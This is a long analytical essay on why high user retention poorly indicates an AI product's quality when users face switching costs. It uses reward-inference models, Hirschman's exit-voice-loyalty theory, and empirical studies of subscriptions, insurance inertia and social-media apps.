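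In the gridworlds, B2 was much less dangerous than B3. Freedman and colleagues explain that the robot infers the opposite of the truth when the person's choice is the worst option in the assumed set. In B2 the assumed set contains all the real options, so if the person had at least two, they normally rejected something worse than what they chose. A captive user has only one option, staying. If leaving would be better, staying is the worst option in the developer's assumed set, and the developer concludes the opposite of the truth, as in B3.

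Freedman and colleagues cautiously suggest that a robot's designer should err towards assuming people have too many options rather than too few, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less. The advice fits a robot that watches people demonstrate routes, but it would be bad advice for a developer interpreting retention, where the mistake is to assume that users could have left. They also prove that mistakes of types A1 and A2 cancel out on average when assuming too few options is as likely as assuming too many. Developers who take retention at face value always assume too many, so they can't count on their mistakes cancelling out.

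### A worked example

Most captive users could leave, but leaving would be a burden. Observers who infer quality from a user's decision to stay make a mistake if they ignore that burden. A simple model shows how staying becomes weaker evidence of quality as the burden grows. The numbers below are hypothetical.

Let $x$ be the product's value to a user compared with the best alternative, and let $s$ be the switching cost on the same scale. With $\beta=1$, the formula of Jeon and colleagues becomes

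$$P(\text{stay})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+s)}}$$

Suppose $x$ is $+1$ if the product is good and $-1$ if it is bad, and an observer initially thinks the two are equally likely. If the product were exactly as good as the alternative, half of users would leave at $s=0$, about one in 21 at $s=3$, and about one in 400 at $s=6$.

| Switching cost | Stay if the product is good | Stay if it is bad | Belief that it is good after one stay | Belief that it is good after one departure |
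|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 52.7% | 13.1% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 50.1% | 12.0% |

After one stay, the belief that the product is good equals the chance of staying with a good product divided by the sum of the chances of staying with a good product and with a bad one. At $s=3$, this is 98.2 / (98.2 + 88.1), or 52.7%. At $s=6$, users are almost certain to stay either way, so the belief barely moves from 50%.

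The danger is greatest for an observer who thinks $s$ is 0 when it is 6. They believe each stay is about 2.7 times as likely with a good product as with a bad one. After three users independently stay, they multiply these ratios to get about 20 and become 95% sure the product is good. The true ratio is about 1.006, so after three stays they should be 50.4% sure.

Small mistakes about the switching cost matter much less. If the true $s$ is 0.5 and the observer assumes 0, they will be 73% confident after one stay when they should be 68% confident. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that small errors in a model of human behaviour can be constructed that lead to arbitrarily large errors about what people want. Under assumptions Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, though, the error about what people want grows at most in proportion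 to the error in the model. A developer can probably ignore the effort of changing a bookmark, but not the loss of a promotion.

### How much each user reveals

The same model gives a measure of how much a developer can learn from each user. Write $p$ for the chance of staying, and let $y$ be 1 if the user stays and 0 if they leave. The logarithm of the probability of the observed outcome is $y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)$. Its slope with respect to $x$ is simply $y-p$, and the average square of that slope is

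$$I(x)=p(1-p)$$

Statisticians call this quantity the Fisher information. A developer needs fewer users to estimate $x$ to a given precision when each user supplies more of it. If $x=0$, the information per user is 0.25 at $s=0$, 0.045 at $s=3$ and 0.0025 at $s=6$. To estimate $x$ with a standard error of 0.1, the developer therefore needs 400 users at $s=0$ and about 40,000 at $s=6$.

Large companies have far more than 40,000 users, but the calculation also assumes that the developer knows $s$. Economists have estimated switching costs in some markets, as a later section describes. The developer can't work out $s$ from retention alone, however many users they observe, because the formula contains only the sum of $x$ and $s$. For example, a good product with $x = 1$ and $s = 4$ has the same sum as a bad one with $x = -1$ and $s = 6$, so 99.3% of users stay with either.

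A proposition in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) covers such cases. If two possible worlds would produce exactly the same records but call for different actions, any method that uses only the records must behave the same way in both. A method that is right 80% of the time in one world can therefore be right at most 20% of the time in the other. Any such method will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, and more records of the same kind won't help. A reliable statement of what people want, an experiment, or a good reason to rule out one of the worlds can help.

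The developer could distinguish the two products by removing the switching cost completely for some randomly chosen users, because 73% would then stay with the good product and 27% with the bad one. Lowering the cost by the same amount for both products would not work, because the two sums would still be equal.

Very high retention should make an observer suspect that leaving is hard. Suppose the observer thinks $s$ is equally likely to be 0 or 6 for a group of users. After seeing one user stay, they should be 58% confident that the product is good. If ten users all stay, their confidence should be lower, at about 53%, because they should now be 98% sure that these users face the high switching cost. Ten users who could leave freely would be unlikely to all stay, even if the product were good.

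Knowing about a barrier therefore prevents false confidence, but it doesn't recover the missing information. An observer who knows that $s$ is 6 still learns almost nothing from a stay. Captivity differs in this way from some other complications in human behaviour. In simulations reported in *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong kind of decision-maker impaired learning far more than the irrationality itself did, and a robot that knew how a person was irrational could sometimes learn more from them than from a rational person.

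### Whose experience affects retention

The quantity $p(1-p)$ also has a second meaning. It is the slope of the retention curve, or how much the chance of staying changes when the product gets slightly better:

$$\frac{dp}{dx}=p(1-p)$$

A training method that raises retention gains most from pleasing marginal users, who are close enough to leaving that a small change in quality would decide whether they stay, and almost nothing from pleasing users who will stay regardless. A developer who never trains on retention but picks the version that keeps the most users in a live test has the same incentive.

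In another invented example, an assistant has 1,000 users, for whom it is exactly as good as the alternative. Of these, 900 are captive, with a switching cost of 6, and 100 are free, with no switching cost. One possible update improves $x$ by 0.1 for the captive users, and another improves it by 0.1 for the free users. The first keeps about 0.2 more users on average, and the second keeps 2.5 more. The developer will prefer the second, although the first helps nine times as many people.

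The incentive can also favour updates that harm users. An update that improved $x$ by 0.1 for the 100 free users but reduced it by 0.7 for the 900 captives would still raise retention slightly. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the developer sees only that the update kept more users than the previous version.

This neglect depends on some users being closer to leaving than others. If all 1,000 had a switching cost of 6, the slope would be about a hundred times smaller for everyone, but the updates that helped users most would still raise retention most. With enough data, a developer could use that weak signal to choose the right updates. With a mixed group, more data only gives the developer a more precise estimate of what the free users want. Retention also underweights the wishes of free users who love the product, because they too are far from leaving.

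In 1975, the economist Michael Spence described a similar distortion in how a monopolist chooses quality. *Multidimensional Platform Design*, by Veiga, Weyl and White, explains that higher quality costs the firm money but lets it charge more. How much more it can charge depends on what the improvement is worth to marginal consumers, because they are the ones who would stop buying.

Suppose a newspaper charges every reader the same price. Ninety loyal readers would pay far more, and ten are about to cancel. Better foreign coverage would be worth £5 a month to each loyal reader and £1 to each of the others. The paper can raise its price by only £1 without losing the ten, which brings in £100 a month. If the coverage costs £200 a month, the paper won't provide it, even though readers value it at £460. If the ten marginal readers valued it at £5 and the loyal ones at £1, the paper could raise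 its price by £5 and keep everyone. It would then be willing to spend up to £500 on something its readers value at £140. So a monopolist may provide too much quality or too little, depending on what its marginal customers want.

Weyl (2009), in *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms*, applies the idea to businesses that connect different groups, as newspapers connect readers with advertisers. He suggests that the New York Times may carry too much advertising because its most loyal readers dislike adverts more than its marginal readers do. He gives no evidence for this illustration, and cites research arguing that readers don't dislike advertising at all. Veiga and colleagues extend the analysis to free services. In their model, the price can be anything that users dislike and the company benefits from, so a free chatbot that added advertising would be raising its price.

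Spence's loyal customers value the product at more than its price, so a firm that ignores their wishes leaves them less well off than they could be, but still glad to be customers. Captive users, however, may be worse off with the product than with the alternative, and stay only because of the switching cost. The company neglects both groups for the same reason, but its neglect can do more harm to captive users.

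### What a developer can still learn

A departure can be more informative when leaving is hard, because someone who gives up a great deal to leave a product probably had a strong reason. At $s=0$, a user is about 2.7 times as likely to leave a bad product as a good one. At $s=6$, the ratio is about 7.3. If an observer starts out 50% confident that the product is good, one departure should lower that confidence to 27% at $s=0$ and to 12% at $s=6$.

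Such departures are rare, however. Out of 1,000 users with a switching cost of 6, about seven would leave the bad product and one would leave the good one. They are also easy to confuse with departures that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose 1% of users leave for unrelated reasons, such as taking a job at another company. At $s=6$, those departures outnumber the ones caused by the product, and the ratio falls from 7.3 to about 1.5. At $s=0$, the ratio hardly changes. A developer with captive users should therefore find out why people left before drawing strong conclusions about quality.

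Comparisons between answers also remain informative when users can't leave. A captive user can still say which of two drafts is better, and the switching cost doesn't affect the choice because it is the same for both drafts and cancels out of the formula. Developers can therefore still use these comparisons to rank answers and train a model to write better ones, provided users answer honestly.

Such a ranking doesn't show whether any of the answers is good (see the first section). *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes all the scores add up to zero, but this is only a convention and doesn't change that.

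Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting raters reject every answer they see. They set the value of rejection at zero, so an answer's score becomes

$$R(y)=\log P(\text{choose } y)-\log P(\text{reject all})$$

If raters choose an answer 60% of the time and reject everything 20% of the time, its score is about $+1.1$. If the two figures are swapped, the score is about $-1.1$, and the developer knows that the answer is unacceptable even if it beat its rival. Rho and Lee also warn developers not to even out the data when rejections are very common or very rare, because the rejection rate shows how good the answers are. At least one training dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, let raters mark both answers as invalid, but its creators used the label only to remove those examples from training.

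Rho and Lee tested their method on a small model that wrote film reviews. In place of human raters, they used a program that scores how positive a text is. They had the model write several answers to each of 1,000 requests and picked the one with the highest score predicted by a reward model. With only one answer per request, the reward model approved 104 unacceptable answers. With 32 to choose from, it approved 210, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer that gets a high score by mistake. They reduced the number to 63 by stopping halfway to check the best answer so far and by setting a stricter standard for larger pools. The simulated raters followed the method's assumptions exactly, so the test can't show how consistently real people would use the option to reject.

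Even a reliable rejection option cannot establish whether users would be better off leaving. Rho and Lee's zero is the rater's standard for an acceptable answer to a particular request. An employee may find every summary from an office assistant acceptable and still prefer a rival assistant or reading the documents unaided. The developer could learn this only by including those alternatives in the comparison.

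## Exit and voice as ways to correct a failing product

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman asked how a firm discovers that its product's quality has slipped and what makes it recover. He assumed that the decline was accidental, such as from a lapse in management, and that managers could reverse it. Managers learn of the decline through exit, when customers leave and income falls, or through voice, such as complaints.

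Exit gives a clear warning but little idea of the cause. A bakery owner whose sales drop by a tenth can't tell from the drop alone whether the bread is stale or the new assistant is rude. A customer who complains can tell the owner which it is, though complaining takes effort and may achieve nothing.

### Why a firm needs customers who don't react

If every customer left as soon as quality slipped, the firm would go out of business before its managers could fix anything. If nobody left, the managers would get no warning from sales. Hirschman argued that recovery therefore needs a mixture of alert customers, who warn the firm by leaving, and inert customers, who keep paying while it fixes the product.

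Captive users cannot leave when a product gets worse, so the firm has plenty of time to fix it. But if all its users are captive, the firm may never learn from its sales that the product needs fixing.

Competition can hide a decline too. Suppose two AI assistants both become unreliable, and each month 1,000 people switch from the first to the second while 1,000 switch the other way. All 2,000 have used exit, but neither company has fewer users. Hirschman thought customers might be better off with a monopoly in such a case, because people who keep switching in the hope of something better never complain.

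### Why the best critics leave first

When a price rises, economists expect the customers who valued the product least to leave first. Hirschman pointed out that a fall in quality can work differently, because some people mind it much more than others. Suppose a free state school gets worse. For a family that cares a great deal about teaching, the decline is as bad as losing £10,000 a year, and for another family it is as bad as losing £1,000. If a private school as good as the state school used to be charges £8,000 a year, only the first family will move. Those parents may have valued the state school most, and they were probably the most likely to complain to the head teacher about the decline.

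The users who love a product may therefore be closer to leaving than implied by the previous section's model, which measured quality on one scale for everyone. Someone who chose an assistant for its careful references may be the first to leave when the references become unreliable.

This pattern depends on customers having a better product to switch to. If every alternative is worse than the declining product, its most demanding customers will stay longest, and Hirschman expected them to use voice more.

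Albert Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway performed badly despite strong competition from lorries, even for peanuts travelling about 800 miles to the ports. The customers who would have complained most switched to lorries, and public money partly covered the lost income, so exit weakened voice without putting much pressure on the railway.

Hirschman used the term "lazy monopoly" for a firm whose income is secure enough that its managers would rather lose their critics than satisfy them. A little competition helps these managers because it gives the critics somewhere else to go. An employer could produce the same effect by excusing the loudest critics of an AI tool from using it. Complaints would fall and average ratings would probably rise, but the tool would be no better for those still required to use it.

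Hirschman argued that loyalty, an attachment that makes people reluctant to leave, can keep customers from leaving too early. Loyal customers may stay long enough to complain, and their threat to leave can carry weight because they clearly don't want to. Loyalty can also lead them to put up with a bad product without complaining.

### When a company can ignore a complaint

In Hirschman's theory, blocking exit has two opposing effects. It should produce more voice, because people who can't leave have to speak up if they want anything to change. But it also removes the threat of leaving, which gives a company a reason to listen.

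*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) describes a small game that shows when losing the threat to leave matters. The game is about a government that takes something from a citizen, but it also fits a company that makes its product worse to save money. Suppose the company gains 1 by taking away a benefit worth 1 to the user. The user can leave, put up with the loss, or complain at a cost of $c$. Leaving is worth $E$ to the user, and putting up with the loss is worth 0. Keeping the user is worth $L$ to the company.

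| Outcome | User's payoff | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves without complaining | $E$ | $1$ |
| User stays and says nothing | $0$ | $1+L$ |
| User complains, company restores the benefit | $1-c$ | $L$ |
| User complains, company refuses, user leaves | $E-c$ | $1$ |
| User complains, company refuses, user stays | $-c$ | $1+L$ |

The solution starts with the last move. After a refusal, the user leaves only if $E$ is above zero. If the company knows the user will stay, it gets $1+L$ by refusing and $L$ by restoring the benefit, so it refuses however much it values the user. If it knows the user will leave, it does better by restoring the benefit when $L$ is greater than 1.

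Suppose $c=0.2$, $L=3$ and $E=0.3$. A complaint works, because the company gets 3 by restoring the benefit and only 1 by refusing, and the user ends up with 0.8. Now suppose the company introduces a file format that no rival can read, which lowers $E$ to $-0.2$. The company now gets 4 by refusing and still gets 3 by restoring the benefit. The user can see this and doesn't complain, even though the grievance is the same and the company values the user as much as before.

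Users with very good alternatives don't complain either. If leaving is worth $E=0.9$, the user leaves at once, even though the company would have given in, because a successful complaint is worth only 0.8.

Clark and colleagues also let the government decide whether to take the benefit. It takes nothing from people if it depends on them and they could leave, so the most powerful people seldom need to use their voice. A company that receives few complaints may therefore have satisfied users who could easily leave, or unhappy users who know that complaining is useless.

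In the basic game nobody complains in vain, because each side knows the other's payoffs. People in real life do complain in vain, and Clark and colleagues explain this by uncertainty. A user who could leave may complain to a company that turns out not to need them. But uncertainty can help captives if the company doesn't know who they are. Let $p$ be the share of complainers who would leave if refused. Restoring the benefit for everyone is worth $L$ per user, and refusing everyone is worth $1+(1-p)L$ on average, so giving in pays when

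$$p>\frac{1}{L}$$

With $L=3$, the company gives in if more than a third of the complainers could leave, and the captives get their benefit back too. The captives would do better to complain through the same channel as free users, without revealing that they are stuck. Employees would find that hard, because a developer can easily see which accounts belong to an employer.

The game assumes that the company made the product worse deliberately and gained by it. For the accidental declines Hirschman describes, telling the company about the fault may be enough to get it fixed. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of the first public complaints, and nothing suggests that it had wanted the model to flatter users so much. But repairing even an accidental fault costs money, and a company has no financial reason to pay for the repair if its users will stay anyway.

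### Harder to leave, worth organising

In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach (2006) is more hopeful about people who have trouble leaving, because he treats voice as collective bargaining. In his model, the members of an organisation and its leaders divide something worth 1. If the members leave, they get $q_M$ and the leaders get $q_L$. These add up to less than 1, so both sides can gain if the members stay.

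Members who haven't organised receive an offer just good enough to keep them, which is $q_M$. If they organise, at a cost of $w$, they split the gains from staying equally with the leaders, and their share becomes

$$x=\frac{1+q_M-q_L}{2}$$

Suppose $q_L=0.2$ and $w=0.25$. When leaving is fairly easy, with $q_M=0.6$, members get 0.6 without organising and 0.7 if they organise. The extra 0.1 is less than the effort of organising, $w$, so they stay silent. If leaving becomes harder and $q_M$ falls to 0.2, organising raises their share from 0.2 to 0.5. They now organise, because they still have 0.25 after subtracting $w$.

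Blocking exit has produced more voice here, as Hirschman expected. It has also left the members much worse off than when they were silent and could leave. If organised complaints increase after a company makes leaving harder, the company shouldn't conclude from them that its users have become more powerful.

By this formula, even members whose alternative is worth nothing could get 0.4 by bargaining, while a captive in Clark and colleagues' game gets nothing. The results differ because Gehlbach assumes that leaders lose out if talks break down, whereas Clark and colleagues assume that the government knows a captive will give in. Captives who organise therefore need a believable way of hurting the other side, such as a strike. Russian workers in the 1990s, who often accepted long delays in their wages, may be a real example of weak bargaining power. Gehlbach suggests that they had little to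 gain from organising, partly because many of their employers dominated the local labour market and had little to fear from losing them.

Loyalty is less clearly beneficial in the same model. If it makes leaving more painful, it lowers $q_M$, just as a switching cost does, and members end up with less. If it makes people more willing to fight for improvements, it lowers $w$ and can leave them better off. Fondness for an assistant could therefore make an employee easier to neglect or more determined to get the assistant fixed.

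Gehlbach also finds that leaders always benefit from making it harder for members to organise. Blocking exit is riskier for leaders because, although it lets them offer members less, it also makes members more likely to organise.

### Neglect

Researchers studying unhappy couples and dissatisfied employees added a fourth response, neglect, which means putting less into a relationship or job and letting it deteriorate. In the resulting exit-voice-loyalty-neglect typology, loyalty means waiting patiently for things to improve. Researchers have since applied the typology to local government services and city schools.

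Clark and colleagues count neglect as a form of exit, since the person withdraws something the other side wanted. That makes sense for an employee who stops making an effort, because the work suffers. But an employee who has given up on an AI assistant as far as the rules allow can still meet a usage quota by requesting summaries and never reading them, and the usage figures would not show the neglect.

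### Complaints to airlines

Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2021), in *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty*, used 4 million tweets to or about US airlines to study how voice depends on competition. They compared the daily number of tweets about an airline in each city with how punctual its flights were that day. People tweeted more when punctuality got worse, and the increase was greater where the airline operated a large share of the flights.

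This is what Hirschman would expect if passengers with fewer alternatives complain instead of leaving. Gans and colleagues explain it with a relational contract, an informal understanding that lasts because both sides expect to deal with each other again. By complaining, the passenger gives the airline a chance to make amends, which it takes to keep the passenger's future business. Their model predicts that these contracts are more likely in markets with little competition.

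The airlines' replies fit this explanation. Gans and colleagues reported in 2017 that airlines were more likely to answer tweets from customers in the markets they dominated. According to the study's online appendix, airlines replied to 21% of about 3.5 million tweets overall, and to 36% of the roughly 2 million sent to the airline's own account. By subtraction, they replied to only about 1% of the tweets not sent to that account.

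But many of a dominant airline's passengers could still take a rival's flight, drive or stay at home. In terms of Clark and colleagues' game, they may have a modest but positive $E$, while the airline has a large $L$. The study therefore suggests that people with poor alternatives complain more, but people with no alternatives could behave quite differently.

An airline can also reply to a complaint without improving its service. A passenger who tweets about a missed connection may get a seat on the next plane, but that won't make later flights more punctual. In slides released by the FTC (2016), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, a discussant asked whether voice affected the airlines' quality, and whether Twitter was simply another way to reach customer service.

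### When exit and voice rise together

In 1993 Hirschman returned to his theory to explain the collapse of East Germany. Gehlbach recounts that exit had seemed to weaken voice there for four decades. West Germany gave East Germans citizenship automatically, and even after the Berlin Wall went up, at least 10,000 people emigrated each year. The regime encouraged some of its loudest critics to join them, much as a lazy monopoly might. Protest was also dangerous, as the violent suppression of an uprising in 1953 had shown.

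In May 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria. Tens of thousands of East Germans left, while others filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin to demand change. Hirschman had to explain why exit and voice now "worked hand in glove".

He argued that the regime's failure to stop the exodus showed East Germans that its authority was declining. The exodus may also have shown people how many of their neighbours were unhappy, which would have made protest feel less lonely and less risky. Clark and colleagues emphasise that East Germans could now credibly threaten to leave. The Soviet Union, meanwhile, had not intervened against reform in Poland and Hungary. These changes happened within months of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

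Pfaff and Kim's 2003 study, which Gehlbach cites, compared counties and towns within the country. It found that protest increased with emigration where few people left and decreased with it where many did. Some emigration seems to have encouraged those who stayed to protest, but heavy emigration probably left too few people to do so.

East Germans could see their neighbours leaving, but users of an AI assistant rarely see retention figures, so other people's departures can't encourage them in the same way. If people are required to use the assistant, there may be no departures.

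Steinsson's *Institutional Change on Digital Platforms* compares Facebook, Wikipedia, Digg and Reddit, and argues that websites listen to users most when the sites are small and users can easily go elsewhere. Digg, a link-sharing site, ignored its users when Reddit was a credible alternative, and many left. Facebook removed its users' advisory role once it had no serious rival. Wikipedia is an exception because its early contributors won rules that gave them power, and those rules remained after leaving had become impractical. These are only four cases, but Wikipedia's suggests that people can protect their voice if they obtain formal rights while they can still leave.

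### The Stack Exchange dispute

A dispute over AI at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites moderated by volunteers, involved both exit and voice. In 2023 the company introduced policies on AI-generated content without consulting the moderators. Community Data Science Collective's *AI Didn't Start the Fire* describes what followed, using more than 2,000 messages from the network's policy forum and interviews with 14 community members.

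Moderators and contributors suspended moderation and signed public petitions. Some left for Codidact, a community-run alternative. The interviewees described years of frustration at having less and less say in the company's decisions, so the AI policies seem to have set off a dispute that was already building. The study may well miss people who gave up quietly, since it relies on those who posted in the policy forum or agreed to be interviewed.

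The moderators could hurt the company without leaving, by withholding the unpaid work it depended on. Ordinary users of an AI assistant have nothing comparable to withhold. They could stop clicking thumbs-down, but the developer might take that as a sign that they were more satisfied.

The Community Data Science Collective recommends binding agreements that require a platform to take account of its community's views. It also recommends making it practical for people to leave with their data, arguing that companies are more likely to listen to people who can leave.

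### Exit and voice in AI feedback

Hirschman's categories help to sort the signals that AI developers collect, although some of the most common ones fit neither exit nor voice.

| Signal | What it is | If the user can't leave |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling, or not coming back | Exit | It almost disappears |
| Using the product less | Partial exit | A quota can hide it |
| Thumbs-down or written comment | Voice | It remains possible, with no threat behind it |
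| Complaining in public | Voice with an audience | It remains possible, but may be risky at work |
| Deleting a suggested edit | Neither: the user rejects one answer | It can still be informative |
| Logging in to meet a quota | Neither | It mostly reflects the rule |
| An employer's renewal of a contract | The buyer's decision not to exit | It reflects the user's view only if the buyer asks |

Cursor uses annoyed follow-up messages as a training signal. A programmer who types "no, that's wrong again" is talking to the model and may not expect anyone at the company to find out. The message counts as voice in Hirschman's sense only if the programmer hopes to change the product, not just the next answer.

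A thumbs-down is a very limited form of voice. It carries no threat to leave, nobody negotiates on the user's behalf, and the user seldom gets a reply. But it takes almost no effort, so people may click it even without much hope that anything will change. A large number of these clicks can be very useful to a developer trying to find out where its model invents references.

User feedback is less useful against a change that benefits the developer. Suppose the developer switches an office assistant to a cheaper model that gives worse answers. Many employees click thumbs-down, but the developer expected that and knows their employer requires them to keep using the assistant. The employer can usually cancel the contract, so employees may do better to complain to their employer than to the developer. Complaining to the employer gives them some influence if it wants to know what they think, or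 if they have representatives who can bargain with it (discussed in a later section).

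## Switching costs and network effects

The worked examples in earlier sections used invented switching costs, but economists and marketing researchers have measured real ones, mostly in older markets such as insurance, banking and newspapers. They found that many people keep paying for things they no longer want, and that satisfaction predicts repeat purchases less well where switching is hard.

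### Bargains for newcomers

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2004) traces switching costs to investments that work with only one seller, such as the effort of learning a software package. Companies can also create switching costs deliberately. Airlines give repeat customers free trips, and Gillette repeatedly redesigned its razors so other companies' blades wouldn't fit.

Suppose any company spends £100 a year to serve a customer, and switching companies takes time and trouble that the customer values at £40. In the second year, a company can charge its existing customers almost £140, because moving to a rival that charges £100 would cost them £140 in total. Each new customer therefore brings about £40 in second-year profit, so companies competing for new customers cut the first-year price to about £60. The customer pays about £200 over the two years, the same as without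 any switching cost.

Klemperer calls this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. In the simplest models, as in this example, the bargain makes up for the ripoff, but in most of the models Klemperer surveys, switching costs raise profits at customers' expense. There was little convincing evidence from real markets at the time. Farrell and Klemperer point out in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that competition to lock customers in can be even fiercer than ordinary competition. That helps people choosing a product for the first time, but the company no longer has to compete so hard for them once they have settled in.

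A company can do the same with quality instead of price. An AI developer might offer new users its best model with generous limits, then move them to a cheaper model once they have a year of saved work. Users would sign up because the initial offer was good, but retention in the second year would mostly reflect how hard it is to leave.

When a company must charge old and new customers the same price, and many of its customers are locked in, it gains more by charging them a high price than by attracting newcomers with a low one. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect, and it leads large companies to lose market share gradually to smaller ones. Newcomers choose the cheaper rival, so a large company can lose share even if few existing customers leave. Its share of new customers would therefore give an earlier warning than its retention rate, which could look excellent throughout.

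### When a payment card expires

Most subscriptions renew automatically, so a subscriber who does nothing stays. But when a bank card expires or goes missing, the subscriber usually has to enter the new card's details, and doing nothing cancels the subscription. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used this reversal to find out how many subscribers would stay if they had to decide.

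They used records from a large US payment card network for August 2017 to December 2021, and chose ten popular services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. Their final sample contained about 635,000 subscriptions whose owners got a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up. The share of the original subscribers who remained fell by two percentage points in an ordinary month, but by eight points a month around a card replacement. Spending on groceries and petrol soon returned to its old level on the new cards, so people probably hadn't moved their subscriptions to a different account.

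To estimate what this was worth to the companies, Einav and colleagues modelled subscribers who forget. In a typical month, each subscriber has some chance of thinking about the subscription, and cancels if it is no longer worth the price. In the month of a new card, everyone thinks about it. The typical-month chance that best fitted the data averaged 18% across the ten services, ranging from about 4% to 50%.

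Forgetfulness prolonged subscriptions much more at some services than at others. At one service, the average subscription lasted 14.2 months but would have lasted 3.9 if subscribers had reconsidered every month. At another, it lasted 23.8 months and would have lasted 20.4. On average, forgetfulness raised a service's revenue from a given group of subscribers by 87%.

A second model, in which subscribers never forget but find cancelling a nuisance, fitted nearly as well and gave an average increase of 120%. Einav and colleagues think forgetting matters more, though they call the evidence circumstantial. Some people who lapsed may have wanted to stay but not got round to entering the new details. Across the whole sample, about 20% of those who stopped paying for two months or longer came back within the roughly two years the study followed them.

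Forgetting also affects the evidence differently from a true switching cost. In the earlier model with no switching cost, 73% of users stay with a good product and 27% with a bad one. If only 18% of them consider whether to stay in a given month, about 95% stay with the good product and 87% with the bad one. An observer who began 50% sure that the product was good should be only 52% sure after seeing someone stay. But a departure is exactly as informative as if everyone were paying attention, because only people who have considered the choice leave. A true switching cost also makes departures rarer, but it makes each one more informative.

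Subscribers who forget to cancel are easy for a developer to identify, because they keep paying for a service they don't use. A developer will mistake them for loyal users if it measures retention by payments rather than activity.

### Comparing old customers with new ones

The economist Benjamin Handel measured inertia another way, in employees' choice of health insurance. He compared two groups of about 1,500 people who were almost identical demographically. One group had joined the year before premiums for comprehensive insurance rose, and the other joined the year they rose. Many in the earlier group already had comprehensive insurance and would keep it unless they chose something else.

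New employees were much less likely than existing ones to choose the comprehensive plan, according to Handel's summary in LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014). After allowing for people's health and their dislike of risk, Handel estimated that employees lost an average of $2,032 a year by not changing plans. An insurer that looked only at renewals would have thought the plan was still popular.

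This comparison comes close to the definition of lock-in, since newcomers show what people would choose if they were starting afresh. A firm that lets its staff choose between two AI assistants could make a similar comparison. If most new recruits choose assistant B while most longer-serving staff stay with assistant A, inertia may explain part of A's retention. But the longer-serving staff have also learned how to get good results from A, so it may be the better assistant for them. Handel's method works best when each option would serve old and new customers equally well.

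### How well satisfaction predicts repeat purchases

If customers could leave freely, satisfied customers should return much more often than dissatisfied ones. *How Procedural, Financial and Relational Switching Costs Affect Customer Satisfaction, Repurchase Intentions* is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 153 articles covering 133,734 customers. It separates three kinds of switching cost. Financial costs include exit fees and lost reward points, procedural costs are the time and effort of finding and learning to use an alternative, and relational costs come from attachment to a brand or its employees.

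The meta-analysis grouped industries by whether each kind of switching cost was high or low, and measured how strongly satisfaction predicted both what customers said they would do and what they did. A coefficient of 0.4 means that when satisfaction rises by one standard deviation (a measure of spread), the outcome rises by 0.4 of its own standard deviation, other things being equal.

| Kind of switching cost | Intention to buy again: low cost | Intention to buy again: high cost | Actual repurchase: low cost | Actual repurchase: high cost |
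|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Procedural | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Relational | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

When any of the three kinds of cost was high, satisfaction predicted actual repurchase only about half as well as when it was low. The staying formula predicts this, since dissatisfied customers also return when leaving is hard. Satisfaction still had some predictive value. Not all customers in industries with high switching costs are captive, and the most dissatisfied presumably still leave.

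The exact figures are uncertain because industries with high switching costs differ from others in many ways, and few of the studies recorded both switching costs and actual purchases. A well-known earlier study by Burnham, Frels and Mahajan, of 158 credit card customers and 144 telephone customers, found no sign that switching costs weakened the link between satisfaction and the intention to stay.

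High financial switching costs are the exception in the table. When these costs were high, satisfaction was more strongly linked to what customers intended to do, but much more weakly linked to what they did. A company that asks customers whether they plan to stay may therefore misjudge how much satisfaction affects their behaviour.

The gap between intention and satisfaction can still be useful. Battacharya, Hewett and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Predictive Value of Excess and Deficit Customer Patronization Intentions*, used it to look for bank customers who were stuck. They asked people how satisfied they were and how likely they were to leave within six months, then calculated how strongly a person with that level of satisfaction would usually intend to stay. Someone who is unhappy with their bank but sure they will stay has a large excess of intention over what their satisfaction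 predicts.

In a panel of customers from 21 banks, people changed their main bank in 7.5% of the cases observed. An intention to stay that was unusually weak for the person's level of satisfaction helped predict who would change, but an unusually strong one did not. In follow-up studies, though, this excess intention to stay was higher where switching costs were higher, so it seems to partly reflect them. It may also reflect affection for a bank that a question about satisfaction does not capture. An AI developer could easily ask users about their satisfaction and intention to stay, then ask those with the largest excess what keeps them.

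### Apps that students would pay to remove

Each of these customers could leave on their own, but when a product has network effects, leaving may be worthwhile only if others leave too. People also want to join the product they expect everyone else to join. Klemperer describes how this can remove a dominant company's incentive to improve. If everyone believes that the company could improve its product to win back any customers it lost, everyone will keep choosing it, and it may never have to improve.

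Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, describe an experiment that measured how much people value an app while everyone else uses it, and how much they value its existence. More than 1,000 US college students answered questions about TikTok or Instagram. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later pick an amount at random and offer it only to those whose answers implied they would accept it.

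The researchers first asked how much a student would have to receive to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on. They then asked the same question on the assumption that they were asking all the other participants at the student's university to deactivate too. Finally, they asked what the student would pay, or need to receive, for all the participants to deactivate together. These are the average answers from people who used each app:

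| What users were asked to value | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Quitting when others have the same offer | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone quitting together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

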